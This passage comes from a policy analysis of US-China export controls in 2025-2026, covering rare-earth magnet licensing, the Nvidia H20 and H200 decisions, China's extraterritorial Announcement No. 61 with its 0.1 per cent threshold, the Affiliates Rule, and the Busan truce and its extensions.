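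Both governments described the same exchange, so there is little doubt that the United States traded design software for magnets. The trade data are also consistent with this. Magnet shipments to the United States rose more than sevenfold in June, and in July they were 4.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025).

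The United States removed its software rule, which returned Chinese chip designers to their position in May, but China kept its April licensing rule and approved more applications under it. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that licensing remained highly selective even after magnet exports to Europe recovered. MOFCOM still decided which companies could buy and how much each shipment could contain, and it did not tolerate stockpiling. It could slow approvals again without announcing a new rule, while BIS would have to write to the software companies again to restore its restriction.

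### Whether the H20 was part of the deal

The evidence on Nvidia's H20 chip is less clear. In April the administration had told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China "for the indefinite future", citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use it in a supercomputer. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. Its American rival AMD received similar assurances, according to TechCentral's *Trump U-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* (2025).

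The next day, Lutnick linked the decision to the minerals. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said, as The Japan Times reports. On 23 July he said that the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls in exchange for looser Chinese restrictions on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, also described the reversal as part of the trade negotiation. Yet in June, when members of Congress asked Bessent about the London agreement, he had denied that it was a quid pro quo. Asked whether the administration planned to ease controls on advanced chips, he said it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*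 (2025) reports these statements. When an interviewer raised the quid pro quo again in July, Bessent used the word "mosaic".

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified on 12 June that his agency did not approve controls to gain leverage in trade talks, but based them on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". This was hard to reconcile with what Lutnick had said in London two days earlier about the late-May restrictions. In July, two senior Democrats quoted Kessler's testimony against Lutnick and Bessent in a letter published by the Democrats on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

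Commercial motives may also explain the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump days before the announcement, and the New York Times reported that Trump had decided by the end of the meeting to lift the restriction. Officials also gave business reasons. Bessent argued that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so the restriction only cost Nvidia sales and pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Lutnick, quoted by Fortune, wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack".

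These reasons fit poorly with the idea that the concession was valuable. If Chinese buyers could get an equally good chip from Huawei, permission to buy the H20 was worth little to them. The permission would still have been worth something if Huawei could not make enough chips, but Bessent did not address that.

China's published statements do not show whether it traded minerals for the H20. MOFCOM's statement of 4 July, a reply to a question about other goods, did not mention the chip. When reporters asked about it on 15 July, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised American attempts to "blockade" China and did not describe a bargain. Magnet shipments had recovered sharply before Nvidia's announcement, so China did not wait for the chip before issuing licences, though it may have acted on a private promise.

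American negotiators probably did raise the H20 in the talks, since three senior officials said or implied that they had. It is much less certain that this secured any additional magnets. Huang's lobbying and the concern about Huawei might have led the administration to allow sales of the chip again anyway, and by presenting the decision as part of a trade deal, the administration could answer critics who saw it as a gift to China.

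### National security controls become negotiable

American governments had generally kept national security export controls out of trade negotiations with China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make these controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". In London, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had told the Associated Press that negotiating over the controls would be unprecedented.

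In their July letter on the H20 reversal, the two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, argued that either the chip had threatened national security in April and the administration had now given up that protection, or it had not and the administration had restricted a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China committee, also objected, saying that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek.

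The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a government believes a chip carries some risk but accepts it to obtain magnets its factories and weapons makers need. The statute that the letter quotes also allows export controls that significantly further American foreign policy, so bargaining is not obviously outside its purpose. The administration could have made this case openly, but its officials gave Congress one account in June and television interviewers another in July. This made it harder to judge whether a future control was a security measure or something to trade away.

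The United States needs help from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lose sales when their governments restrict chipmaking machines. Padilla asked why allies should accept tougher restrictions if Washington was prepared to trade away its own. China also had a new reason to hold up minerals in response to future American controls.

In the summer of 2025, China regained access only to products that it had been able to buy at the start of the year. The design-software rule was weeks old, and the H20 restriction dated from April. Trivium China thought from the start that the software rule looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy. The older limits on Nvidia's most advanced chips and on chipmaking tools stayed in force, and Sacks said that the United States would still not sell China its best semiconductors.

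### Tariffs, markets or minerals

Trump gave a different explanation, saying he had made the Geneva deal to save China from the factory closures and unrest that his tariffs were causing, according to GDN Online. Others thought the tariffs had hurt the United States too much to last. By late May, investors were calling Trump's habit of retreating from his threats "TACO", short for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

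These explanations are fairly strong for the Geneva pause. At 145 and 125 per cent, the tariffs made much of the trade between the two countries unprofitable, so both governments had a reason to lower them regardless of the magnet shortage. The shortage was also only weeks old. It may have added to the pressure on American negotiators, but they would very likely have gone to Geneva without it.

Tariffs explain the June agreement much less well. CSIS notes that the London framework largely preserved the Geneva terms. The two sides exchanged export licences for the easing of export restrictions. Trump's tariff threat had also weakened. In the last week of May the US Court of International Trade ruled against many of his tariffs, though an appeals court reinstated them while the case continued. When Trump and Greer accused China of breaking the Geneva agreement that Friday, neither threatened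 to raise tariffs on China again. Wachtmeister concludes that China's mineral controls played a significant part in the course of the trade war, and the events of June are the best evidence for this.

They are also evidence of American leverage. China approved licences for the carmakers' suppliers only after the United States had cut off design software and other goods, so the American restrictions may have pressed China to release the magnets as much as the magnet shortage pressed the United States to lift the restrictions. The two pressures overlapped too closely to measure separately. China's processing deadline adds to the difficulty, because the first applications were due for a decision around the time of the London talks anyway.

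Most of the visible pressure on Washington came from carmakers rather than AI companies. No American data centre had to close for lack of Chinese magnets, but the government changed its rules on chip software partly to keep car factories open. China could therefore use its minerals to put pressure on American chip policy even when chipmakers had enough stock to wait out a shortage.

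## October 2025: The rare-earth rules that reached foreign factories

American and Chinese negotiators met again in Madrid on 14 and 15 September 2025. According to Geopolitechs, Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep its existing technology restrictions but add no new ones. Two weeks later BIS issued a rule that, by MOFCOM's account, affected thousands of Chinese companies. On 9 October MOFCOM announced controls on rare earths that applied to factories outside China.

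### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September. Under the rule, any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more companies on the Entity List automatically comes under the same restrictions as its owners. The rule also applies to subsidiaries of companies on BIS's list of military end users. Before the rule, an American exporter could supply a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List as long as BIS had not listed the subsidiary by name.

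The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, including those held through other firms, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a chipmaker and another owns 20 per cent, the chipmaker needs licences too. Where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. A significant stake below 50 per cent is a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to investigate further. The rule would not have covered Honor, because Huawei had sold the business outright.

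The rule also threatened companies outside China, such as the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In a briefing reproduced in Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025), a MOFCOM spokesperson cited Dutch court documents and said American officials had urged the Netherlands to replace Nexperia's Chinese chief executive so that the company could escape the restrictions.

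The rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days. MOFCOM condemned it within about an hour. BIS suspended it that November and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### The announcements of 9 October

On 9 October, the first working day after the National Day holiday, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published six export-control announcements, four of them jointly with customs. The law firm Pillsbury lists the goods and technologies that require a licence under each announcement.

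| Announcement | What needed a licence | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond powder and crystals, diamond wire saws, grinding wheels, and some machines for growing diamond | 8 November |
| No. 56 | Furnaces, presses and other equipment for processing rare earths and making magnets, with ores and chemical extractants | 8 November |
| No. 57 | Five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and many products containing them | 8 November |
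| No. 58 | High-performance lithium-ion batteries, cathode materials, graphite anode materials, and the equipment and technology to make them | 8 November |
| No. 61 | Certain rare-earth goods moving between countries outside China | 9 October and 1 December |
| No. 62 | Technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets | 9 October |

MOFCOM's export controls now covered twelve of the seventeen rare earths, including the seven added in April. Of the five new ones, erbium matters most to data centres. Glass fibre containing a little erbium can amplify a light signal directly, so network operators use it on long links between sites. Diamond wire saws are also used in chipmaking, to slice crystals into wafers.

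Announcements No. 56 and No. 62 were mainly a problem for companies trying to produce rare earths outside China. China had already banned exports of some of this technology in 2023. No. 62 added a broad definition of "export" that included patent licensing, hiring, teaching, consulting and joint research. It also barred Chinese citizens from giving substantial help to foreign rare-earth projects without a licence. A Chinese engineer would have needed MOFCOM's permission to work at an Australian refinery. A Chinese company would also have needed permission to sell the refinery an ordinary pump, if the company knew what the pump was for and the pump would contribute substantially to the work.

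The translation in ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* shows that No. 62 took effect on the day it was published. Pillsbury mistakenly gives its planned date as 8 November, which was the start date for the four joint announcements.

MOFCOM also added 14 foreign organisations to its Unreliable Entity List, which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. Most were American defence and intelligence companies, according to Crowell & Moring (2025). The 14 also included TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them. In 2024 it found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, which led to an American investigation of TSMC. The listing prohibited Chinese companies and individuals from giving data to TechInsights.

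### Announcement No. 61, clause by clause

Announcement No. 61 was China's first detailed set of extraterritorial controls. Its legal basis is Article 49 of the dual-use regulations that China issued in October 2024. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the article allows MOFCOM to license trade between foreign countries, but that nobody outside the government knew how the ministry would use it.

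The annex to MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which CSET translated the same day, has two lists. The list of raw materials has thirteen entries: the seven metals from the April rule, four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. The list of products covers samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules that contain either kind of magnet, and sputtering targets made with the seven metals.

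**Clause 1** requires a company outside mainland China to obtain a MOFCOM licence before it exports any of the following to another place outside China:

- (a) a foreign-made item on the product list, if Chinese raw materials from the other list make up 0.1 per cent or more of its value;
- (b) an item on either list that a foreign factory made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets;
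- (c) an item on either list that originated in China.

Shipments to China were exempt. A Dutch toolmaker could send a spare part to a chip plant in Shanghai without a MOFCOM licence, but would need one to send the same part to Taiwan.

Translations of (b) differ on a point that matters to new producers. In CSET's version, the item must contain Chinese rare earths and come from a factory using the listed technologies. Jones Day, Pillsbury and Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) all read it as requiring Chinese technology, wherever the metal comes from. Their reading fits Article 49 better, since that article has a separate category for goods made with Chinese technology. Under their reading, MOFCOM would have had authority over a magnet made in Europe from Australian ore if the factory had used a Chinese process.

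Under **Clauses 2 and 3**, MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for exports to foreign military users, companies on China's Export Control List or Watch List, and subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by a listed company. The same applied to exports for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or "improving potential military capabilities". The Watch List is for buyers that fail to cooperate with Chinese checks on who uses the goods, and it was still empty, according to Freshfields' *China Intensifies Export Controls over Rare Earths and Related Technologies* (2025).

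Clause 4 concerns AI hardware most directly. Under it, MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. It would do the same for exports used for those chips' manufacturing equipment, testing tools and materials, or for research on AI with potential military uses. All leading accelerators use processes far more advanced than 14 nanometres, so the clause covered the plants that make them. The memory threshold suits flash memory, which can have hundreds of layers of cells. High-bandwidth memory stacks only a dozen or so chips, so it probably fell outside the clause.

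CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) points out that case-by-case review gives officials considerable discretion to delay or refuse licences, or to attach conditions to them. The wording of clauses 3 and 4 added to that discretion, because an official could treat an AI laboratory's order either as research with potential military uses, which might get a licence, or as a way of improving military capabilities, which in principle would not.

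Clauses 5 to 8 deal mostly with procedure. Exports for emergency medical and disaster relief needed no licence, but the exporter had to notify MOFCOM within ten working days. Other exporters had to apply through MOFCOM's website, and the Chinese text of their documents was the official version. Sellers had to pass a compliance declaration on to their customers. Clause 1(c) took effect on 9 October, and clauses 1(a) and 1(b) were due to follow on 1 December, but China suspended the whole announcement in November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

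### What 0.1 per cent means for a motor and an accelerator

Suppose a German company makes a motor module for a chipmaking tool, sells it for $20,000, and uses $30 worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets. The dysprosium makes up

$30 / $20,000 = 0.15 per cent

of the value. The threshold for this module is $20, so the company would need a Chinese licence to ship it to the Netherlands or the United States. For an accelerator that sells for $40,000, the threshold is $40 of listed rare earths.

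A cheap part reaches the threshold more easily than an expensive machine does. If a toolmaker puts 20 of these modules into a $10 million machine, the dysprosium is worth $600, or 0.006 per cent of the machine's value, so the machine could cross borders freely but a replacement motor for it could not. Mayer Brown reads the rule as applying the test to each "independently usable item", and Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* similarly refers to value "per usable unit". Neither phrase makes clear whether a motor that works only inside one model of machine is independently usable, but the product list includes parts and modules.

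A company would also have to know which materials to count. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, is not on the raw-material list, so only the dysprosium and terbium in a neodymium magnet count. If the magnets in the German module cost $400, a company that counted their full price would calculate 2 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent. Yttrium oxide, which toolmakers use to line etching chambers, is not on the list either. A Japanese company could therefore have exported a coated chamber part without a licence under the new rule, although it still depended on the April licences for its powder.

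The announcement does not explain which price to use. After the April rule, the European price of dysprosium oxide rose by as much as 289 per cent. At the old price, $10 worth of dysprosium in a $20,000 module would have made up 0.05 per cent of the module's value, well below the threshold. At the peak price, the same dysprosium would cost about $39, or 0.19 per cent, which is above the threshold. China could therefore bring more foreign products under the rule by making dysprosium scarce abroad.

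The April announcement had set no minimum content for magnets, but by June customs was already using 0.1 per cent as the threshold for declaring them, according to a Ningbo trade association cited in SMM's *Update on Export Control of Rare Earth Permanent Magnets and Magnetic Materials* (2025).

The April controls had also left out motors, speakers and other devices that contain magnets, according to a MOFCOM answer reported in SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025). As the two rules were written, a Chinese factory could export a motor to South Korea without a licence, while a Japanese factory using Chinese dysprosium would need China's permission to send a similar motor there. That would have given Korean buyers a reason to choose the Chinese motor.

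### Whether the rule covered a finished AI chip

Many Americans understood the rule to cover almost any product with a trace of Chinese rare earths. Asia Business Daily's *Unprecedented Joint Press Conference by Treasury Secretary and Trade Representative* reports an example given on 15 October by the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. He said a company that made a smartphone in South Korea would need China's approval before selling it to Australia, because the phone's chips might contain Chinese rare earths. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Tough Rocks* that the controls applied to any manufactured good that met the 0.1 per cent test. Fortune (2025) quotes his warning that China could now "forbid any country on Earth from participating in the modern economy".

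The product list supports a much narrower reading. It has no entry for chips, phones or computers. Parts and modules count if they contain one of the listed magnets, but an AI processor contains no magnet. The list covers rare-earth sputtering targets, but not the films that chipmakers deposit with them. On 16 October, in a briefing that Pekingnology reproduced, a MOFCOM spokesperson said the controls on foreign-made goods were "strictly limited" to magnets, related components, sputtering targets and some other items already on China's control list. Reuters' *China Accuses US of Stoking Panic by Distorting Rare-Earth Controls* (2025) reports that trade negotiators and analysts around the world had been unsure of the controls' scope until then.

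The compliance declaration contains the best textual argument for the broad reading. According to its template, if a customer built a controlled item into another product, and Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of that product's value, the rule covered that product too. The wording doesn't require the new product to be on the product list. CSET's introduction to its translation of the MOFCOM notice also describes the controls as applying to semiconductor and AI devices that contain the listed magnet or target materials.

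Even on the broad reading, an accelerator would almost certainly fall below the threshold. At $1,000 a kilogram, $40 would buy 40 grams of rare earth, and the films on a chip weigh a tiny fraction of a gram. Greer's smartphone would probably fall below it too, since an $800 phone would need to contain 80 cents' worth of the listed metals to reach it. A hard drive would be a closer case, because it contains strong magnets and sells for much less than an accelerator. A $300 drive with 30 cents' worth of dysprosium would be right at the threshold.

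The narrow reading is the better one, but even under it the rules could still have disrupted the supply of AI chips through the machines that make them. Lithography machines and ion implanters need magnets containing the listed elements, and chip plants order replacement parts for years after they buy a machine. Geopolitechs reports that, according to a person familiar with ASML, the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. Under clause 4, a motor bound for an advanced chip plant in Taiwan would have had to wait for a case-by-case decision from Beijing.

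### Comparison with the American rules

MOFCOM's rule has the same structure as the American rules on foreign goods, with one test for content and another for technology.

| | Announcement No. 61 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | 0.1% of value | 25% for most destinations, 10% for a few, none for some chipmaking tools |
| Technology that brings foreign goods under control | Chinese rare-earth and magnet technology | Specified American technology and software |
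| Subsidiaries | At least 50% owned by companies on two Chinese lists | At least 50% owned by listed companies (Affiliates Rule) |
| Advanced logic chips | 14 nanometres or below | 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| Advanced flash memory | 256 layers or more | 128 layers or more |

The chip thresholds in the right-hand column come from the BIS rule of October 2022. Geopolitechs also compares No. 62's limits on Chinese citizens with the American limits on US citizens who help Chinese chip plants.

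MOFCOM needed a much lower content threshold because rare earths are cheap. At 25 per cent, the rule would have covered the $20,000 motor module only if it contained $5,000 worth of them. The ministry answered American criticism by pointing out that the United States uses a threshold of zero for some goods. That is correct, but the zero threshold applies only when those goods go to certain destinations. No. 61 applied to trade between any two countries outside China, such as Germany and the Netherlands, whatever their policy towards China.

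More importantly, China changed how it used its power over minerals. Henry Farrell, who co-developed the idea of weaponized interdependence, wrote in the newsletter Programmable Mutter that China had previously relied on "mysterious blockages" and other informal restrictions, such as those Japan experienced in 2010. Now, he wrote, it was openly claiming authority over the semiconductor supply chain and had written regulations to support the claim. Foreign companies can comply with published rules, so a government can influence what they do without stopping any shipments.

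### Could MOFCOM have enforced it?

A customs officer in Rotterdam has no duty to check for a Chinese licence, and Chinese officials cannot inspect a shipment from Germany to the United States. No one can tell where a finished motor's dysprosium came from by looking at it. In the Washington Examiner's *China may not be able to follow through rare earths trade war*, Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called it "almost impossible for China to track all these shipments".

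MOFCOM planned to have companies do much of the tracing. A Chinese exporter of raw dysprosium would give its customer a declaration listing the rare-earth content as "100%". The customer would work out the percentage for its magnets and pass on its own declaration, as would each later buyer. Freshfields compares these declarations to the notices that American exporters attach to controlled goods, and says they also make the material traceable through the supply chain. A magnet maker that blended Chinese and Australian metal would have to decide how much of each went into which batch.

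Licence applications would have given MOFCOM more information, which Scissors thought was their purpose. Scissors argued that a threat to block shipments abroad was a bluff in October 2025 but would become credible once companies supplied the data. The ministry would also have needed far more staff to use the data, since its export control bureau had struggled that spring with applications from exporters inside China alone.

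MOFCOM could have punished a foreign company that ignored the rule, even without help from a foreign court. The simplest penalty would have been to stop Chinese producers from selling it rare earths. The ministry could also have put the company on the Export Control List, which would have cut it off from all Chinese dual-use items, or on the Unreliable Entity List, which would have ended its trade with China. Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute, another Washington think tank, thought a single violation could put a whole country's access at risk.

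Penalties this large can deter violations even if officials rarely catch anyone. Suppose a magnet maker would earn $1 million from an unlicensed sale but lose $50 million if China cut off its supply. The sale loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 2 per cent. A carmaker's supplier or a toolmaker with large sales in China would probably have complied for this reason. A defence contractor might not have, because MOFCOM would have refused it a licence anyway and it had little legitimate supply to lose.

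Compliance would have been slow for everyone. *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, cites industry estimates that aggressive enforcement could delay some advanced chips by three to six months. Six months is plausible for a part that crosses several borders. A magnet might go from Japan to Germany to be built into a motor, then to a toolmaker in the Netherlands, and finally to a chip plant in Taiwan as a spare. If each of the three exports waited nine weeks for a licence, the delays would total 27 weeks. Chip plants with spare motors in stock would not have been affected for some time.

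This analysis is based on the text of the rules, because China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods before any company had to obey them. Only clause 1(c), which covered Chinese goods resold from one foreign country to another, took effect, and it was in force for about four weeks. The threat was still somewhat credible in October 2025, because factories had stopped for lack of Chinese magnets only a few months earlier.

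### MOFCOM's reasons

MOFCOM presented the controls as a non-proliferation measure. In its first statement, translated in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), the ministry said that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users, sometimes after processing them, and that some had illegally acquired Chinese rare-earth technology and used it to supply the military. Three days later a spokesperson said the ministry had told other governments in advance and expected a "very limited" effect on supply chains. "China's export controls are not export bans," MOFCOM said, promising to approve all compliant applications for civilian use and to consider general licences that would spare companies applying for each shipment.

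The military explanation fits part of the rule, because a magnet maker in a third country can easily sell to an arms manufacturer, and a control that stops at China's border can't prevent that. The explanation fits clause 4 less well. A magnet is no more dangerous in a machine for 14-nanometre chips than in one for 28-nanometre chips, so the thresholds make more sense as a reply to the American chip controls.

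MOFCOM described its new port fees on American ships as countermeasures but did not officially call the rare-earth controls retaliation. But when reporters asked about the American reaction to the controls, its spokespeople complained about the Affiliates Rule and said the United States had introduced 20 measures against China in just over 20 days. Mayer Brown and Jones Day both link the controls to the Affiliates Rule. Greer rejected that account and described the controls as part of a broader plan to dominate global supply chains.

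The Affiliates Rule probably explains the timing of the announcements better than their content. MOFCOM could have added a 50 per cent clause in ten days, even with a public holiday in between. It is much less likely to have drafted long technical lists of furnaces, extractants and alloys in that time, and the legal basis for No. 61 was already a year old. Ren Yi, an influential Chinese blogger quoted by Geopolitechs, wrote that a country cannot build such a system overnight and should have it ready in case it is needed. Ren called the controls a kind of "training", meant to make American officials consider the consequences before imposing new restrictions during negotiations.

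President Trump responded on 10 October by announcing an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, to start on 1 November or sooner, and export controls on "critical software".

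## October 2025 to December 2026: The truce and its extensions

Trump gave China three weeks to respond before the new tariff was due to start. Huld (2025), in *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*, reports that he threatened to impose it unless China reversed its decision on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October 2025, two days before the deadline. China agreed to suspend its 9 October rules for a year, and in exchange the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Washington also dropped the 100 per cent tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025).

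### What each side suspended

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the more detailed account of the terms, listing Chinese commitments well beyond the October rules. China would suspend the retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025, suspend or remove its other countermeasures from the same period, and end its investigations of American chip companies. It would also help Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspend its measures against China's shipping industry.

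The Affiliates Rule is the only BIS control among the American concessions. China accepted the truce without getting any of the limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools lifted.

Most of the suspensions were due to end on 10 November 2026. That September the two governments agreed to extend them by two months, and in November each changed its rules to match. BIS filed its extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension on 5 November, and MOFCOM announced most of the Chinese extensions on 9 November. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees and sanctions on 11 companies on its Unreliable Entity List. On 24 November MOFCOM extended the pause in its ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The first pause in that ban ran to 27 November, which probably explains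 why the new one ends later than the rest of the truce.

| Side | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | End of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules of October 2025 on rare earths, batteries and synthetic diamond | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations listed in April 2025 | Suspended, but exporters need licences | About 10 January 2027 |
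| China | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force | – |
| China | Earlier licences for gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony, indium phosphide and others | In force | – |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force | – |
| United States | Affiliates Rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Second-term tariffs above about 20 per cent | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
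| United States | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools (since 2022) | In force, and tighter since November 2026 | – |

When MOFCOM suspends a ban, exporters still need licences. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that companies must apply to sell dual-use items to the 16 American organisations, and that the ministry would approve applications that met its requirements. Similarly, MOFCOM no longer refuses gallium exports to American buyers in principle, but suppliers still need its approval under the 2023 rule, and it can delay that approval.

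Defence contractors gained least from the truce, since the ban on dual-use exports to American military users has no end date.

The short deadlines also give both governments leverage, because either can threaten the other by declining to sign an extension. If neither acts before 10 January, the October rules and the Affiliates Rule return without either government having to draft or announce a new control.

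### Did China promise general licences?

The governments disagreed from the start about the licences that remained. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to benefit American users and their suppliers worldwide. General licences spare exporters a separate application for each shipment. The White House called them "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023".

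China's account was much shorter. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, contrasts the detailed American fact sheet with a "high-level statement" that MOFCOM issued in response to press enquiries. Huld noted on 7 November 2025 that China had not yet confirmed the promise of general licences and that the April controls remained in place. Huld therefore considered Trump's claim that the rare-earth issue had been "settled" not entirely true.

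MOFCOM said that December it had approved some general licences, but the controls remained in place. The ministry chose which exporters received the licences and could let them lapse. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article of 1 December, reports that exporters of dysprosium, terbium and the other five elements still needed case-by-case licences.

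The dispute resembles the one after the Geneva talks, when American officials also believed they had secured more than the published text contained. Without an agreed text of the Busan terms, outsiders cannot tell whether China broke a promise or the White House overstated one. The American version is hard to reconcile with MOFCOM's formal notices, which suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium but not the April licensing requirements. If Chinese negotiators did agree to remove the April controls in practice, they left the ministry free to decide how.

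### How much China shipped in 2026

American officials complained about rare-earth deliveries throughout the year. In a call on 6 November, Bessent and Greer told China's lead negotiator, Vice Premier He Lifeng, that Beijing had to carry out its commitments immediately. The officials said American companies had trouble getting enough rare earths and other critical minerals, according to *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China expressed "serious concern" during the call about recent American trade restrictions.

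The magnet data show a smaller problem than the complaints suggest. China exported 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August 2026, down 13 per cent from a year earlier and 20 per cent from July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The monthly fall implies that July's exports were about 640 tonnes, slightly above the average of about 620 tonnes a month in the first quarter of 2025, before the licences. August's exports were 17 per cent below that average.

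Yet in late November Reuters still found rare-earth shipments "far below" their level before the trade war escalated (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). The most likely explanation is that magnet exports recovered while exports of metals and oxides did not, as happened with yttrium oxide in 2025. The magnet total can also hide a shortage of magnets containing dysprosium if exports of ordinary magnets make up the tonnage.

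Chinese commentators presented the licences as permanent. In August, experts quoted in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) described a broader effort to tighten oversight across the supply chain and protect strategic resources. The government would be unlikely to let a state newspaper present the controls this way if it planned to phase them out.

### New Chinese controls during the truce

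MOFCOM also continued to impose new restrictions, though on narrower targets than in October 2025. On 8 June 2026 the United States added companies to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later MOFCOM put ten American organisations on its Export Control List, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the measure largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports but expects it to delay American defence and rare-earth projects and raise their costs. The two rare-earth producers were trying to reduce American dependence on China, so MOFCOM was using its leverage partly to preserve that dependence.

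In August China tightened controls on exports of drone parts and technology to the United States. MOFCOM was responding to import restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission and to the addition of more than 40 Chinese organisations to an American forced-labour list on 31 July. The two sides' lead negotiators had spoken by video the day before the listing. In Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the response restrained and threatened further countermeasures if the United States introduced more restrictions.

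American allies had less protection. According to Global Times, in February 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on its Watch List, which had been empty in October 2025. The ministry also added Japanese organisations to its Export Control List and justified the controls as a check on Japan's "remilitarization". The suspension of the October rules applied worldwide, but nothing in the American account of the Busan meeting barred China from using its older controls against Japan, which makes many of the materials and machines for American chips.

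### The H200: American permission and Chinese reluctance

The United States loosened its chip policy during the first year of the truce. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy the next month. The H200 is from an older generation than Nvidia's best chips, but it has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which had caused the argument in July. The White House fact sheet on the Busan meeting mentions neither chip.

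According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia sent H200 chips from factories in Taiwan to China through the United States, which allowed the US government to collect a 25 per cent import tariff. Opponents in Washington objected that the sales would give China's AI laboratories more computing power and narrow the American lead.

For months, very few Nvidia H200 chips reached China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then American officials were approving more buyers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) attributes the weak deliveries to continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

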